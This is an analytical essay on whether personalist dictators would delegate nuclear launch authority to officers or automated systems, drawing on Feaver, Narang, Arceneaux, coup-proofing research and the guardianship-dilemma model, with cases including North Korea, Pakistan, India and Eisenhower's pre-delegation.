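# Whether personalist regimes would delegate nuclear launch authority to machines

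## What do personalist rule, delegation and automated launch mean?

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, rules and equipment through which a state guards its nuclear weapons, orders their use or holds them back. In practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order their use appears to rest with a single head of state, according to a paper from the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. A dictator with this authority faces two dangers. Officers who can fire nuclear weapons without him could turn that power against him, but if only he can order a launch, an enemy can try to disarm him by killing him first. Strategists use the term "decapitation" for an attack meant to kill a state's leader or cut the leader off from the forces. A machine that fires the weapons once the ruler is dead would seem to remove both dangers. Research on nuclear command and on dictatorship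 bears on whether any ruler would accept one.

Kim Jong Un's position in North Korea is an example of the problem. In 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test, South Korean lawmakers learned of a plan named Korean Massive Punishment and Retaliation. Military sources told the press that, at any sign that the North was about to use a nuclear weapon, ballistic missiles and high-explosive shells would destroy the districts of Pyongyang where its leaders might be hiding (Panda, 2022, *South Korea’s “Decapitation” Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits*). The newest South Korean missiles carry warheads of more than 8 tons and can reach bunkers over 100 metres underground, according to The Korea Daily's *Kim Jong-un briefed on special forces plans infiltrating South Korea’s missile command*.

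Suppose that Kim is in such a bunker when his staff report missiles rising from the south, and he has a few minutes to decide. If he orders a nuclear strike and the report is false, he has started a war that will probably kill him. If he waits and the report is true, he may soon be dead, with nobody left who has permission to fire. He could have given his generals permission months earlier to launch without him, but then generals he does not trust would have been able to use nuclear weapons throughout that time.

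The danger became less hypothetical on February 28, 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Landay, Stewart and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that the attack was timed to a meeting between the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top aides. Khamenei died in the first hour, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Iran had no nuclear weapons and went on fighting under new leaders, so the case shows only that an opening strike can kill a head of state. Analysts in Seoul thought North Korea would take note of that alone. In The Korea Times' *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as ‘much more real’* (2026), Oh Gyeong-seob of the Korea Institute for National Unification expected the North to keep threatening immediate nuclear retaliation for any strike on its leadership. That threat is believable only if a person or machine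 can carry it out after Kim's death.

### Personalist rule

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one person, not a party, army or royal family, controls policy and appointments. *How Dictatorships Work*, by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines it more fully as a regime in which the dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power" and the bodies that restrain dictators elsewhere, especially the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee, cannot restrain him. In a party regime, the executive committee can overrule or remove the leader, as senior officers can in a military regime. In a monarchy, a royal family holds power and decides who inherits it.

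Outward form is a poor guide, because a party committee can meet every month and decide nothing. Geddes and colleagues therefore argue that data on dictatorships have to capture informal decision-making as well as formal rules. Their data cover dictatorships from 1946 to 2010, year by year, and record observable things that each ruler did. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, sort eight of the indicators into a party group and a military group:

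- **Party and offices:** access to office depends on personal loyalty; the ruler created a new support party after seizing power; he controls appointments to the party executive committee; that committee is absent or a rubber stamp.
- **Armed forces:** the ruler personally controls the security apparatus; he promotes officers loyal to himself or from his own support group, or forces others to retire; he has created a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to himself; he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

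A statistical model turns the eight answers into one score between 0 and 1. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, treats personalism as a latent trait, meaning one that nobody can observe directly but that makes each of the indicators more likely. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that an indicator is present under a ruler with personalism θ is

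1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where every indicator has its own a and b. The number b marks how much personal power a ruler needs before the indicator is more likely present than absent. The number a marks how sharply the indicator separates rulers just below that point from rulers just above it. A step that only the strongest rulers take therefore says most about the top of the scale, while a common one, such as promoting friends, mainly sorts the weak from the middling.

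Scored this way, personalism is a matter of degree and can change while a ruler is in office. Older work used fixed labels, as in Barbara Geddes's 1999 typology, which gave each regime a single type for its whole life. The political scientist Milan Svolik, quoted by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, objected that such types are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". For example, a regime can have both a dominant party and a dictator who has stripped that party of power.

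North Korea is hard to classify. Several datasets list it as a one-party dictatorship, but three generations of one family have ruled it, which might suggest a monarchy. In *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, Song and Wright built an index from ten indicators and found the Kim regime more consistently personalist over time than China or Vietnam, although all three have similar ruling parties. Kim Il-sung, the founder, took control of the army first and then the party, and had largely finished within a decade. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find similar priorities across dictatorships, with new rulers putting more effort into personalising the military than the party.

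The measure has three limitations. Its military indicators overlap with coup-proofing, the measures that make it hard for soldiers or officials to overthrow the ruler, such as rival forces and loyalty-based promotion. A finding that personalist rulers coup-proof more than other dictators is therefore partly built into the measure. Coders also carry answers forward, so in Song and Wright's data a ruler who once purged senior officers counts as a purger for the rest of his time in office. The series stops in 2010, before Kim Jong Un or Xi Jinping took power, so a score for either man must come from another source.

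A leader can have sole authority to launch without being a personalist ruler. An American president may order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone, and nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). But sharing that authority is riskier for a personalist ruler. A president who lets officers launch in an emergency risks an accident or a rash commander, but has little reason to fear a coup. A dictator who has jailed some of his officers and passed over others has to consider a coup as well.

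### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons should always fire when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these aims the always/never problem. Each precaution that serves one aim weakens the other. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes how letting lower commanders launch allows a state to respond faster, but means fewer people have to agree before a weapon is fired. Close central oversight guards against unwanted use, but it takes time and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a decapitation strike on the leadership. Leaders can't focus only on "never", because deterrence is thought to depend on being able to launch even after a surprise attack, as *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) notes.

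Permission to launch is separate from the ability to launch. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), Narang (2019) gives the example of British Trident submarines, which always carry everything the crew would need to fire, whatever its orders. A ruler who fears a coup should worry about ability more than permission, because a mutinous officer would act without permission.

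States can withhold the ability to use a nuclear weapon in several ways. The simplest is to require more than one person to act. South Africa kept its six weapons disassembled, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives. Other states store warheads apart from missiles, so that a rebellious unit holding one would still lack the other. The best-known technical barrier is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It allows only a few tries. Modern versions are part of the warhead's design and hard to bypass, but Narang stresses that such locks have only ever been guaranteed to delay unauthorized use. Someone with enough skill who holds the weapon long enough may get past the lock.

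Every nuclear-armed state eventually has to give someone other than the leader the ability to launch, because the leader does not personally fire the missiles. Narang and Arceneaux both conclude that the useful question is when this happens.

Under **assertive control**, the top leader keeps the physical or procedural ability to prevent any launch he has not ordered. He gives up that ability only late in a crisis, possibly after nuclear weapons have already hit his territory. Warheads and missiles are typically kept apart, and locks are extensive. Both scholars place China in this category.

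Under **delegative control**, lower commanders are able to launch without a fresh order from the top, even in peacetime. The weapons are assembled and have few locks or none. Narang counts much of the American Cold War force in this group and thinks two kinds of state could end up in it. One trusts its personnel and procedures enough to see little risk in delegating. The other delegates out of desperation, because its command links might not survive the first shot. Narang doubts that any state is that desperate now, but suggests that Pakistan may have been, briefly, after its 1998 tests and during the Kargil War with India.

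**Conditional delegation** keeps control assertive in peacetime and passes it to lower commanders in a crisis or after an attack. Narang's main example is Pakistan today. Its weapons sit in storage, often in separate parts, until the Indian army mobilises. Crews would then probably assemble the short-range Nasr missiles and prepare to move them towards the front, and the soldiers holding them could from then on perhaps fire without an order. Both scholars also put North Korea in this group, though Narang does so as a hypothesis. Arceneaux notes that an adversary may read preparations for the switch as a sign of attack, and that political oversight weakens just as misperception becomes more likely.

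The arrangements differ most when communications fail. A force under assertive control "fails safe", meaning that it launches nothing without orders from the top. A force under delegative control "fails deadly" because the people holding the weapons can still use them. Failing safe has a drawback for a ruler who expects a decapitation strike, since killing him may be enough to prevent a launch.

### Who decides at the moment of launch

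These categories all assume that a person ends up holding the weapon. Machines add two further possibilities, and the clearest difference is who makes the choice at the last moment.

| Arrangement | Who decides at the moment of launch | If the ruler is already dead |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler alone | The ruler | No authorised launch |
| Pre-delegated officers | Officers he named beforehand, if the stated conditions arise | The officers can still launch |
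| Named successor | The next in line, once the ruler is dead or out of reach | Depends on whether the successor survives and the forces obey |
| Semi-automatic retaliation | A duty crew, after machines detect an attack and pass on launch authority | The crew can launch or refuse |
| Automated launch | Nobody; a machine applies conditions set earlier | The weapons fire if the conditions hold |

Pre-delegation gives named people authority in advance to launch if stated conditions arise. Panda recounts that the United States adopted it under Eisenhower in the 1950s, amid worry that a president might be dead or unreachable in a war. It differs slightly from delegative control, because an officer can have standing permission to launch and still lack the code that unlocks the warhead.

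Naming a successor seems a smaller concession because only one other person gains power, but a deputy who attends the ruler's meetings can die in the same strike. The strike on Tehran also killed several of Khamenei's top lieutenants, Landay and colleagues reported, citing Israel. Keeping the deputy well away would reduce that risk, but such a deputy, holding launch authority, would be close to the kind of rival that coup-proofing exists to prevent.

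Semi-automatic retaliation keeps a human crew in the launch chain, but the crew no longer waits for the ruler's order because the machinery has already passed on the authority to fire. The Soviet system Perimeter is the standard example.

In an automated launch, a machine launches once preset conditions hold, with no human decision at that moment. Much of nuclear command can run on machines without meeting that definition. In automated warning, satellites and radars can detect missiles and computers can work out where they will land, which affects what a leader knows and how soon. Automatic relays can carry an order across a damaged network, which makes the order more likely to arrive. In both cases, a person still chooses whether to launch.

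Loose wording often hides the difference between delegating launch authority to people and automating it. The Washington Times (2024) mentioned decentralising launch authority through automated protocols as one hedge against decapitation, and North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system. Either phrase could describe a machine that launches the weapons or an officer who follows sealed orders.

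Automated launch requires only a simple preset rule. Suppose a ruler switches on a system at the start of a crisis and has his staff send it a coded signal every half hour. If the signals stop for two hours, and sensors around the capital detect the flash and shock of a nuclear explosion, a transmitter sends firing codes to the missiles. A timer, some sensors and a few logical conditions would be enough to trigger the launch. The system does not need machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning might improve the warning by helping to interpret ambiguous sensor readings.

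Choosing the conditions that trigger a launch is harder than building the device. South Korea's plan to kill Kim relies on conventional missiles, so a system that required a nuclear explosion would not launch if he were killed that way. Using lost communications as the only trigger might cause a launch when a cable fails.

Automated launch also requires assembled weapons, because a machine cannot fire a warhead stored in a vault away from its missile. The weapons' locks must be open, or the machine must hold the codes. Arceneaux associates delegative control with assembled weapons that have few working locks. A ruler who automated the launch decision would take it away from his officers, but he would still need guards and technicians around weapons that were ready to fire.

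## What decides who can launch in a new nuclear state?

When a state acquires nuclear weapons, its leaders have to decide how soon anyone else will be able to fire them. The political scientists Peter Feaver, Vipin Narang and Giles David Arceneaux have proposed general explanations of how leaders make this choice. All three consider both foreign enemies and trouble at home, but their theories predict different choices for a ruler who fears both a first strike and a coup.

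### Feaver on time pressure and distrust

Feaver addressed this question first, in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so he worked deductively from the pressures any such state would face. Almost thirty years later, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021), Arceneaux still ranked Feaver's framework and one by Scott Sagan as the most direct attempts to explain the subject.

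One influence on who can launch is what Feaver calls "time-urgency", the degree to which a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. A state with a few missiles, little territory to hide them in and a nuclear-armed neighbour has high time-urgency, because a surprise attack might destroy the missiles before a launch order reached them. Feaver expects states to delegate more as time-urgency rises, because local commanders who can fire on their own don't have to wait for the order.

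The other pressure comes from the state's own soldiers. Feaver expects leaders to delegate more when their relations with the armed forces are stable, and to keep assertive control when those relations are volatile. Arceneaux (2019) points out in *Beyond the Rubicon* that this reasoning treats the leader as a principal and the military as an agent. The military may not do what the leader wants, so the leader decides how much authority to hand over by guessing how it will behave.

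Feaver's two rules imply that a state under great time pressure with a trusted army should delegate, and that a state under little pressure with an untrustworthy army shouldn't. The rules conflict for a small, threatened state whose leader expects his officers to overthrow him, and they provide no way to decide which takes priority. Narang raised this objection in his book, and Arceneaux calls the older theories largely indeterminate for the same reason.

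### Narang's decision tree

Narang's *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) deals with regional nuclear powers, meaning every nuclear-armed state except the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. He set out to explain their nuclear postures, which include the weapons a state builds, how it deploys them and who controls them. He gets round the problem of conflicting pressures by putting his questions in a fixed order, which the Arms Control Association's *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More* lays out in a review of the book:

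1. **Does the state have a reliable and powerful patron?** If so, it adopts a catalytic posture, in which the weapons serve to draw the patron into a crisis on its side.
2. **If not, does it face a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces that could invade?** If so, it adopts asymmetric escalation, threatening to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack.
3. **If neither is true, how do its civilian leaders and its military share power?** Leaders who control the military tightly choose assured retaliation, which means holding the weapons back to answer a nuclear attack. Where the military has more autonomy, asymmetric escalation becomes possible even without a dangerous neighbour.

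Asymmetric escalation depends most on delegation. A threat to fire short-range nuclear weapons at an invading army is not credible if the invaders can overrun the launchers while the crews wait for a code. Assured retaliation allows much tighter control, because the weapons only have to survive a first strike and can be fired later. A catalytic posture should need the least delegation, since a bomb kept in storage is enough to alarm a patron state.

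In Narang's decision tree, a dictator's relations with his military affect the result only if his state is fairly safe from invasion. If he has no patron and faces a stronger army across the border, the tree assigns him asymmetric escalation, and with it some delegation, whether or not he trusts his officers.

In a roundtable on the book at ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, the reviewers Debs and Coe doubted that civil-military relations explained much in the theory, because the security variables already accounted for the vast majority of the cases. They may be right about those cases, but few regional nuclear powers have been personalist dictatorships, so a weak effect in that group is a poor guide to how a dictator who fears a coup would behave.

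Narang (2020) describes his long-standing unease with the distinction between assertive and delegative control, which his own book relied on. The distinction leaves out the states that Arceneaux made central to his theory, those that change their arrangements as a crisis develops.

### Arceneaux's three variables

Arceneaux's theory is also a decision tree, but it predicts when leaders hand over the ability to launch and brings in domestic politics much earlier. His first question, which is close to Narang's second, is whether the state faces a conventionally superior adversary. The adversary must be decisively stronger, in numbers or quality, and close enough, over ground easy enough to cross, to make an invasion practical. A mountain range or a wide stretch of water can be enough to make the answer no. A state that faces such an adversary has reason to make nuclear use easier, so that even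 a limited invasion risks a nuclear response. France did this in the Cold War by placing short-range nuclear missiles under its First Army.

Arceneaux then asks whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as coups, armed rebellion or mass protest. He gives two reasons why these threats push leaders towards assertive control. Keeping control of the weapons denies rivals the resources and influence that come with them. The weapons also symbolise who governs, so leaders who hold them show challengers that they are still in charge.

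The military's autonomy matters only if the answer to both questions is no. Arceneaux judges autonomy by who appoints senior commanders, who decides on weapons and deployments, and whether officers sit on the bodies that make defence policy. The decision tree has five possible outcomes.

| Stronger conventional enemy nearby? | Serious domestic threat? | Predicted control | States he places here |
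|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative | France until 1991 |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No, and the military has much autonomy | Delegative | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
| No | No, and the military has little autonomy | Assertive | India, China |

For rulers who face both threats, Arceneaux offers conditional delegation, an answer that Feaver lacked. It deals with the two threats at different times, but it assumes that a ruler can set aside the danger of a coup during a war. Generals may be most tempted to remove him when he seems about to get them all killed, which is also when conditional delegation would give them usable weapons.

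Arceneaux deliberately left nuclear threats out of the tree. He tested the idea that states delegate because an enemy's nuclear forces could destroy their weapons or command system, and found it weak outside the superpowers. India, for instance, kept assertive control while China's nuclear forces improved.

By his own count, the tree gets seven of eight cases right, with North Korea left out for lack of data. Only seven countries remain without North Korea, so France appears to count twice, once before and once after the end of the Cold War. The tree gets Israel wrong. Israel's armed forces have long had close ties to political leaders and much freedom of action, which should have led to delegative control, but civilians seem to have kept the military out of nuclear decisions from the start.

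The theory matches seven of the eight cases, but that somewhat overstates the evidence for it. Arceneaux studied only India, Pakistan and South Africa in depth, with archives and interviews, and he accepts that the matches elsewhere may be coincidental. Some cases were also easy to predict. China faced no superior invader and kept its military out of nuclear decisions, so the theory's decision tree gives assertive control whether or not the Cultural Revolution threatened the regime, which historians could dispute. Britain and France both kept delegative arrangements after the Soviet threat had gone. Arceneaux attributes this to their autonomous armed forces, but bureaucratic habit would have had the same result.

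In April 1961, French generals attempted a coup in Algeria, where France was then testing nuclear devices. If fear of a coup reliably produced assertive control, France should have been an early example, but it later gave its army nuclear missiles.

### Pakistan

Pakistan is the best available test of what happens when foreign and domestic pressures are both strong. India's conventional forces are far superior to Pakistan's, and Pakistan has faced terrorism, religious extremism and repeated military coups at home.

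Feaver's two rules give opposite predictions for Pakistan. Narang's decision tree does better. He argues that Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation after its 1998 nuclear tests, which Arms Control Wonk (2015) found cogent. The new posture explains why Pakistan wants weapons it can use early in a war with India, but not why it keeps them disassembled until then. Arceneaux's conditional category covers both facts, and Pakistan's locks also fit it. They work somewhat like the permissive action links on American weapons, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them, so a unit cut off from the capital might still be able to fire.

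However, Pakistan is a doubtful model for a personalist ruler because its military, which carries out the country's coups, already controls the nuclear weapons. The prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear forces, but the military-run Strategic Plans Division has the real authority over their use. When the generals prepare to delegate in a crisis, they are handing weapons to subordinates in an army that they lead and mostly trust.

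A dictator in Pakistan's position would be handing launch authority to the people he has spent years coup-proofing against. Pakistan shows that an unstable country can adopt conditional delegation, but not that a ruler who fears his own army would go through with it. North Korea is the only other case, and the evidence there is thin.

### India and South Africa

India has kept some of the tightest controls of any nuclear state. At least until the mid-2000s, the civilian Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, the defence research organisation held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had neither. On Feaver's reasoning, India's circumstances should favour delegation. It has two nuclear-armed rivals, an enemy might have been able to knock out its command system in the early years of its arsenal, and its soldiers have a long record of obeying civilians.

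Arceneaux concludes from interviews with Indian officials and officers that civilian leaders deliberately shut the military out of nuclear affairs, much as they had limited its say over other policy. Narang's decision tree also gives the right result for India, which has no patron to rely on, no neighbour able to overrun it, and civilians firmly in charge. Both theories depend on judging that China, whose army faces India across the Himalayas, isn't an invasion threat of the relevant kind. That judgement seems reasonable, but with a different one both theories would get India wrong.

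Leaders can keep nuclear weapons away from soldiers even when they don't fear a coup. This makes it harder to infer a ruler's fears from his nuclear arrangements, because a secure democracy and a dictatorship whose ruler fears a coup can have similar locks and storage rules. India may be loosening its physical controls, since some of its newer missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached rather than stored separately.

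South Africa also had stable relations between politicians and soldiers, yet it chose assertive control, so Feaver's theory again predicts the wrong outcome. Arceneaux attributes the choice to the apartheid government's fear of domestic upheaval, but he adds that its leaders were reluctant to use the weapons under any circumstances, which made tight control easy to accept.

### Eisenhower's pre-delegation

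Documents on American pre-delegation survive. The President and the Bomb's *Basic National Security Policy* reproduces a basic policy document that left the president to decide what authority to use nuclear weapons he would give in advance. According to the National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes declassified documents, Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s by approving instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory from air attack, and soon came to favour broader ones that would let certain commanders respond to other kinds of attack.

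The drafters tried to limit the authority. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a February 1957 draft that allowed commanders to use only the number and size of weapons they needed, only against military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Eisenhower was still discussing the matter with advisers in December 1958, and he approved detailed instructions late in 1959.

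One clause in the orders for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, applied only if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred and been confirmed through procedures the president had approved, and if communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, was impossible. Censors removed what the commander could then do from the text that the State Department published (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The parallel orders for the Atlantic told the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*).

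Feaver's theory fits this case on both counts, because time pressure was severe and Eisenhower, a former general, had little reason to expect a coup. But the case is a weak test, because scholars based the early theories largely on American experience. Arceneaux designed his tree for regional powers, but it would also correctly predict delegation in the United States, which had a stable government, a fairly autonomous military and no dangerous neighbour. However, the tree does not take into account the threat of a surprise nuclear attack, which is what the instructions were about.

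### How much of this can anyone know?

Pre-delegation stayed hidden for nearly forty years. Documentary proof became public only in March 1998, in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), more than five years after Feaver's article. The National Security Archive (2001) published Eisenhower's actual instructions to his commanders three years later, after an appeal to a government declassification panel.

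The United States is a democracy with procedures for making old secrets public, yet a scholar relying only on documents released by 1990 might have recorded that only the president could authorise nuclear use. That would have been wrong for the most dangerous years of the Cold War. A lack of evidence that a closed dictatorship has delegated launch authority is therefore only weak evidence that it has not.

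Secrecy also makes the scores uncertain. Scholars disagree over whether French submarine crews can launch without codes from political leaders. Arceneaux thinks they can, but he cites an expert who sees tighter control. If the expert is right, Arceneaux's score falls from seven out of eight to six. His one failure, Israel, is also uncertain because almost nothing about its arrangements is public, so the true score could be as high as eight.

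A worse problem is that the reasoning is often circular. Narang writes that scholars often infer how a state controls its weapons from its broader nuclear strategy, and he calls himself the guiltiest of them. If someone concludes that a state must delegate because its strategy calls for early use, that state can't then serve as evidence that early-use strategies lead to delegation. The link can be tested only in the few cases with independent evidence, such as the American documents and Arceneaux's interviews, and none of that evidence comes from a personalist regime.

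### Are small arsenals easier to control?

Some scholars think the dilemma is less severe for new nuclear states than it was for the superpowers. Kenneth Waltz, the best known of these optimists, argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons would make war between states less likely, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon and even one or two that survived could do unbearable damage. Jordan Seng extended the argument to command and control in 1997. In Arceneaux's summary, the optimists hold that a small arsenal is easier to manage and that hiding it is enough to protect it. Leaders who expect their weapons to survive have less need to delegate launch authority in a hurry.

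The point about concealment has held up fairly well. Mobile missiles are hard to hit, even for a far stronger air force that has just seen one launched. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircrews saw 42 launches of Iraqi Scud missiles. They attacked a target after only eight of those launches and probably destroyed no launchers.

Hiding missiles does not protect the person who orders them to fire. An attacker can defeat a retaliatory force by destroying either its weapons or the command system that would order the launch, and Waltz and Seng mostly address the first danger. If a ruler has twenty well-hidden missiles that cannot be fired without him, killing him could leave them intact but unused. The pressure on him to delegate comes from his own vulnerability, which a small arsenal doesn't reduce.

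Sagan's answer to the optimists draws on organisation theory, the study of how large institutions behave. He argues that armed forces have interests of their own, above all money, autonomy and control over operations, and that they cope with uncertainty by relying on routines. They therefore favour offensive plans, which let them set the course of a battle in advance. Arceneaux extends the argument to nuclear weapons, where the same preferences lead officers to want custody of the weapons, few locks on them and standing authority to use them. A state can then end up delegating more than its security requires because its military wanted it to.

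Routines also fail. Sagan documented many near misses with American nuclear weapons and argued that new nuclear states should expect the same. In 2007, after more than half a century of handling nuclear weapons, the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six onto a B-52 in North Dakota, flew them to Louisiana and left them unprotected for about ten hours before anyone noticed.

No regional power has so far used a nuclear weapon by accident or without authorization. This is evidence for the optimists, though it comes from only eight states. Arceneaux also fairly criticizes the pessimists for not saying which states are most likely to fail.

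Sagan's argument is weaker for a personalist regime. A coup-proofed army has little of the autonomy it would need to press for custody of the weapons, so military lobbying is unlikely to lead to delegation. If delegation happens, it will probably be because the ruler chose it. His army can still make mistakes, and officers he promoted for loyalty may make more of them.

### The ruler who fears both

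A dictator may expect both a coup and an enemy first strike. Feaver's theory identifies both problems but doesn't predict which he will prioritize. Narang's theory predicts that if he has no patron and a stronger enemy could invade, he will adopt a posture that requires delegation, however little he trusts his officers.

In Arceneaux's decision tree, the ruler's choice depends on the kind of enemy he faces. If the enemy has a superior army within easy reach, he should choose conditional delegation. If the enemy is a distant power that threatens him with missiles but not invasion, Arceneaux classes the ruler as having no conventionally superior adversary. His fear of a coup then decides the matter, and he should keep assertive control, even though that leaves him vulnerable to decapitation.

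Conditional delegation might not protect a ruler either, because it works only if he recognises the crisis and delegates launch authority in time. A nuclear-armed ruler who died as quickly as Khamenei did could leave behind an arsenal still locked under peacetime controls.

In all three theories, only people receive the ability to launch. Feaver's case for assertive control rests on the fear that officers will disobey or turn on their leader, and Arceneaux's last question concerns the autonomy of a military with its own ambitions. Neither theory accounts for a machine that could launch the weapons but could not want to govern.

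## Why do rulers who fear coups keep weapons under personal control?

A ruler needs soldiers to defend him against invaders and rebels, but soldiers strong enough to do that can also remove him. He can arm them and risk a coup, or keep them weak and risk defeat by invaders or rebels. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships, as McMahon and Slantchev (2015) note in *The Guardianship Dilemma*. Keeping nuclear weapons under his own control seems to let a ruler avoid this choice, because he gets a powerful deterrent without making any general more powerful. Whether this works depends on what makes soldiers turn on a ruler.

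### When soldiers turn on a ruler

Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, traces the danger of coups to repression. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but only an army has the numbers and equipment to put down tens of thousands of protesters. The same resources also let soldiers act against the regime.

A ruler's dealings with the army depend on how badly the ruler needs it to put down mass unrest. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small and out of politics, and accepted that crowds might one day overwhelm the police. Crowds did so in the uprising that began in 2010, and the army chief refused to help. A ruler who faces enormous unrest has to give the army whatever it asks for. Between these extremes, soldiers threaten to intervene, the ruler tests whether they mean it, and a misjudgement on either side can end in a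 coup. In *Contracting on Violence* (2013), Svolik found support for this pattern in data on military interventions, which were most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat.

This account fits nuclear weapons poorly because they are useless against a crowd. If the officers of a missile force have leverage over a ruler, it must come from his need for them against foreign enemies, which is the case McMahon and Slantchev model.

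In the model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how much military strength to give him. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Finally, whoever is in charge has to face an outside threat, and loses everything if it wins. Let S be the general's strength (his competence multiplied by his resources) and T the size of the threat, with the ruler's own guards having a strength of 1. Let b be what the general gets from the existing regime, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country, and let c be the cost of attempting a coup. The general rebels if

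S/(S + T) × [S/(S + 1) − b] > c

The first fraction is his chance of defeating the outside threat, and the second is his chance of winning the coup. This example uses b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the values in McMahon and Slantchev's own illustrations, and a general with a strength of 4, whose coup would succeed 80% of the time. Against a threat of size 2, he would survive 67% of the time, so a coup is worth 0.23 to him and loyalty 0.17, and he rebels. Against a threat of size 6, he would survive only 40% of the time, so a coup is worth 0.02 and loyalty 0.10. He stays loyal because, if he took power, he would have to face the larger threat himself.

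In the model, if the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is, the ruler can always prevent a coup by limiting the general's strength, though this may leave the army too weak to defeat the enemy. Coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat may give his general enough strength to rebel, and the general may do so because he knows the threat is small.

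This model assumes that the threat outlives the ruler, which matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. The assumption is reasonable for a rebellion or a border dispute. In Mali, Tuareg rebels went on fighting after soldiers overthrew the president in 2012. It is less reasonable when the enemy wants to get rid of one man. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said publicly that the bloodshed could also stop if Iraq's military and people forced Saddam Hussein to step aside, as Quinlivan (1999) recounts in *Coup-Proofing*. Officers who believe such an offer have more reason to rebel as the war gets worse, so a ruler who fears decapitation can rely less on the loyalty that the model predicts.

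McMahon and Slantchev also assume that military resources are equally useful for fighting an enemy and for staging a coup. They concede that submarines and fighter jets may be exceptions, but think this has little bearing on the dilemma. The difference matters much more for nuclear weapons. Suppose the state in the example acquires a nuclear arsenal that doesn't help the general take the capital, but makes whoever rules almost certain to survive the threat of size 6. The coup still succeeds 80% of the time, but is now worth about 0.50 to the general, compared with 0.25 for loyalty. A general who was loyal before the state had nuclear weapons would now rebel.

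McMahon and Slantchev do not draw this conclusion themselves, and it holds only if the plotters take over a working arsenal. A ruler can try to prevent that by keeping the codes to himself. Anyone who kills him then inherits weapons that nobody can fire until technicians get past the locks. This protects him from his generals because the arsenal loses part of its value when he dies, but it also gives an enemy a reason to kill him in a first strike.

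Soldiers can betray a ruler without attempting a coup. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the old one. By the same logic, a capable missile officer who expects a career under the next government might not fire when ordered. Personal control of the codes does not prevent this, because a crew still has to carry out the order.

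### What coup-proofing would do to a nuclear force

Quinlivan studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and still held it almost thirty years later, when Quinlivan wrote. The methods Quinlivan identified, and those Talmadge (2016) added in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, concern conventional armies, so their effects on a nuclear force have to be inferred.

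All three states built a second army that answered to the ruler through its own chain of command. It had to be strong enough to stop disloyal troops near the capital, but not to win a civil war. De Bruin, in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, finds that coups succeed less often against rulers who have such forces. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from a single brigade in 1980 to twenty-eight brigades during the war with Iran. Saddam then needed protection from the Guard itself, and after the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, which reportedly also helped hide forbidden weapons from United Nations inspectors.

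A nuclear-armed ruler would probably give his weapons to a force like Iraq's Republican Guard. The regular army couldn't easily seize them, but it might also be unable to include them in its war plans. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. Deciding where to base the weapons is harder. Powell (2017) notes that a ruler may be reluctant to send his coup-proofing forces away from the capital, but mobile missiles survive by scattering across the countryside. The ruler can keep the missiles and guards together near his palace, where an enemy will look first, or he can send away the guards he relies on to stop a coup. Taking the weapons from the army might also provoke it. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats military retaliation as a serious risk for any dictator who divides his forces.

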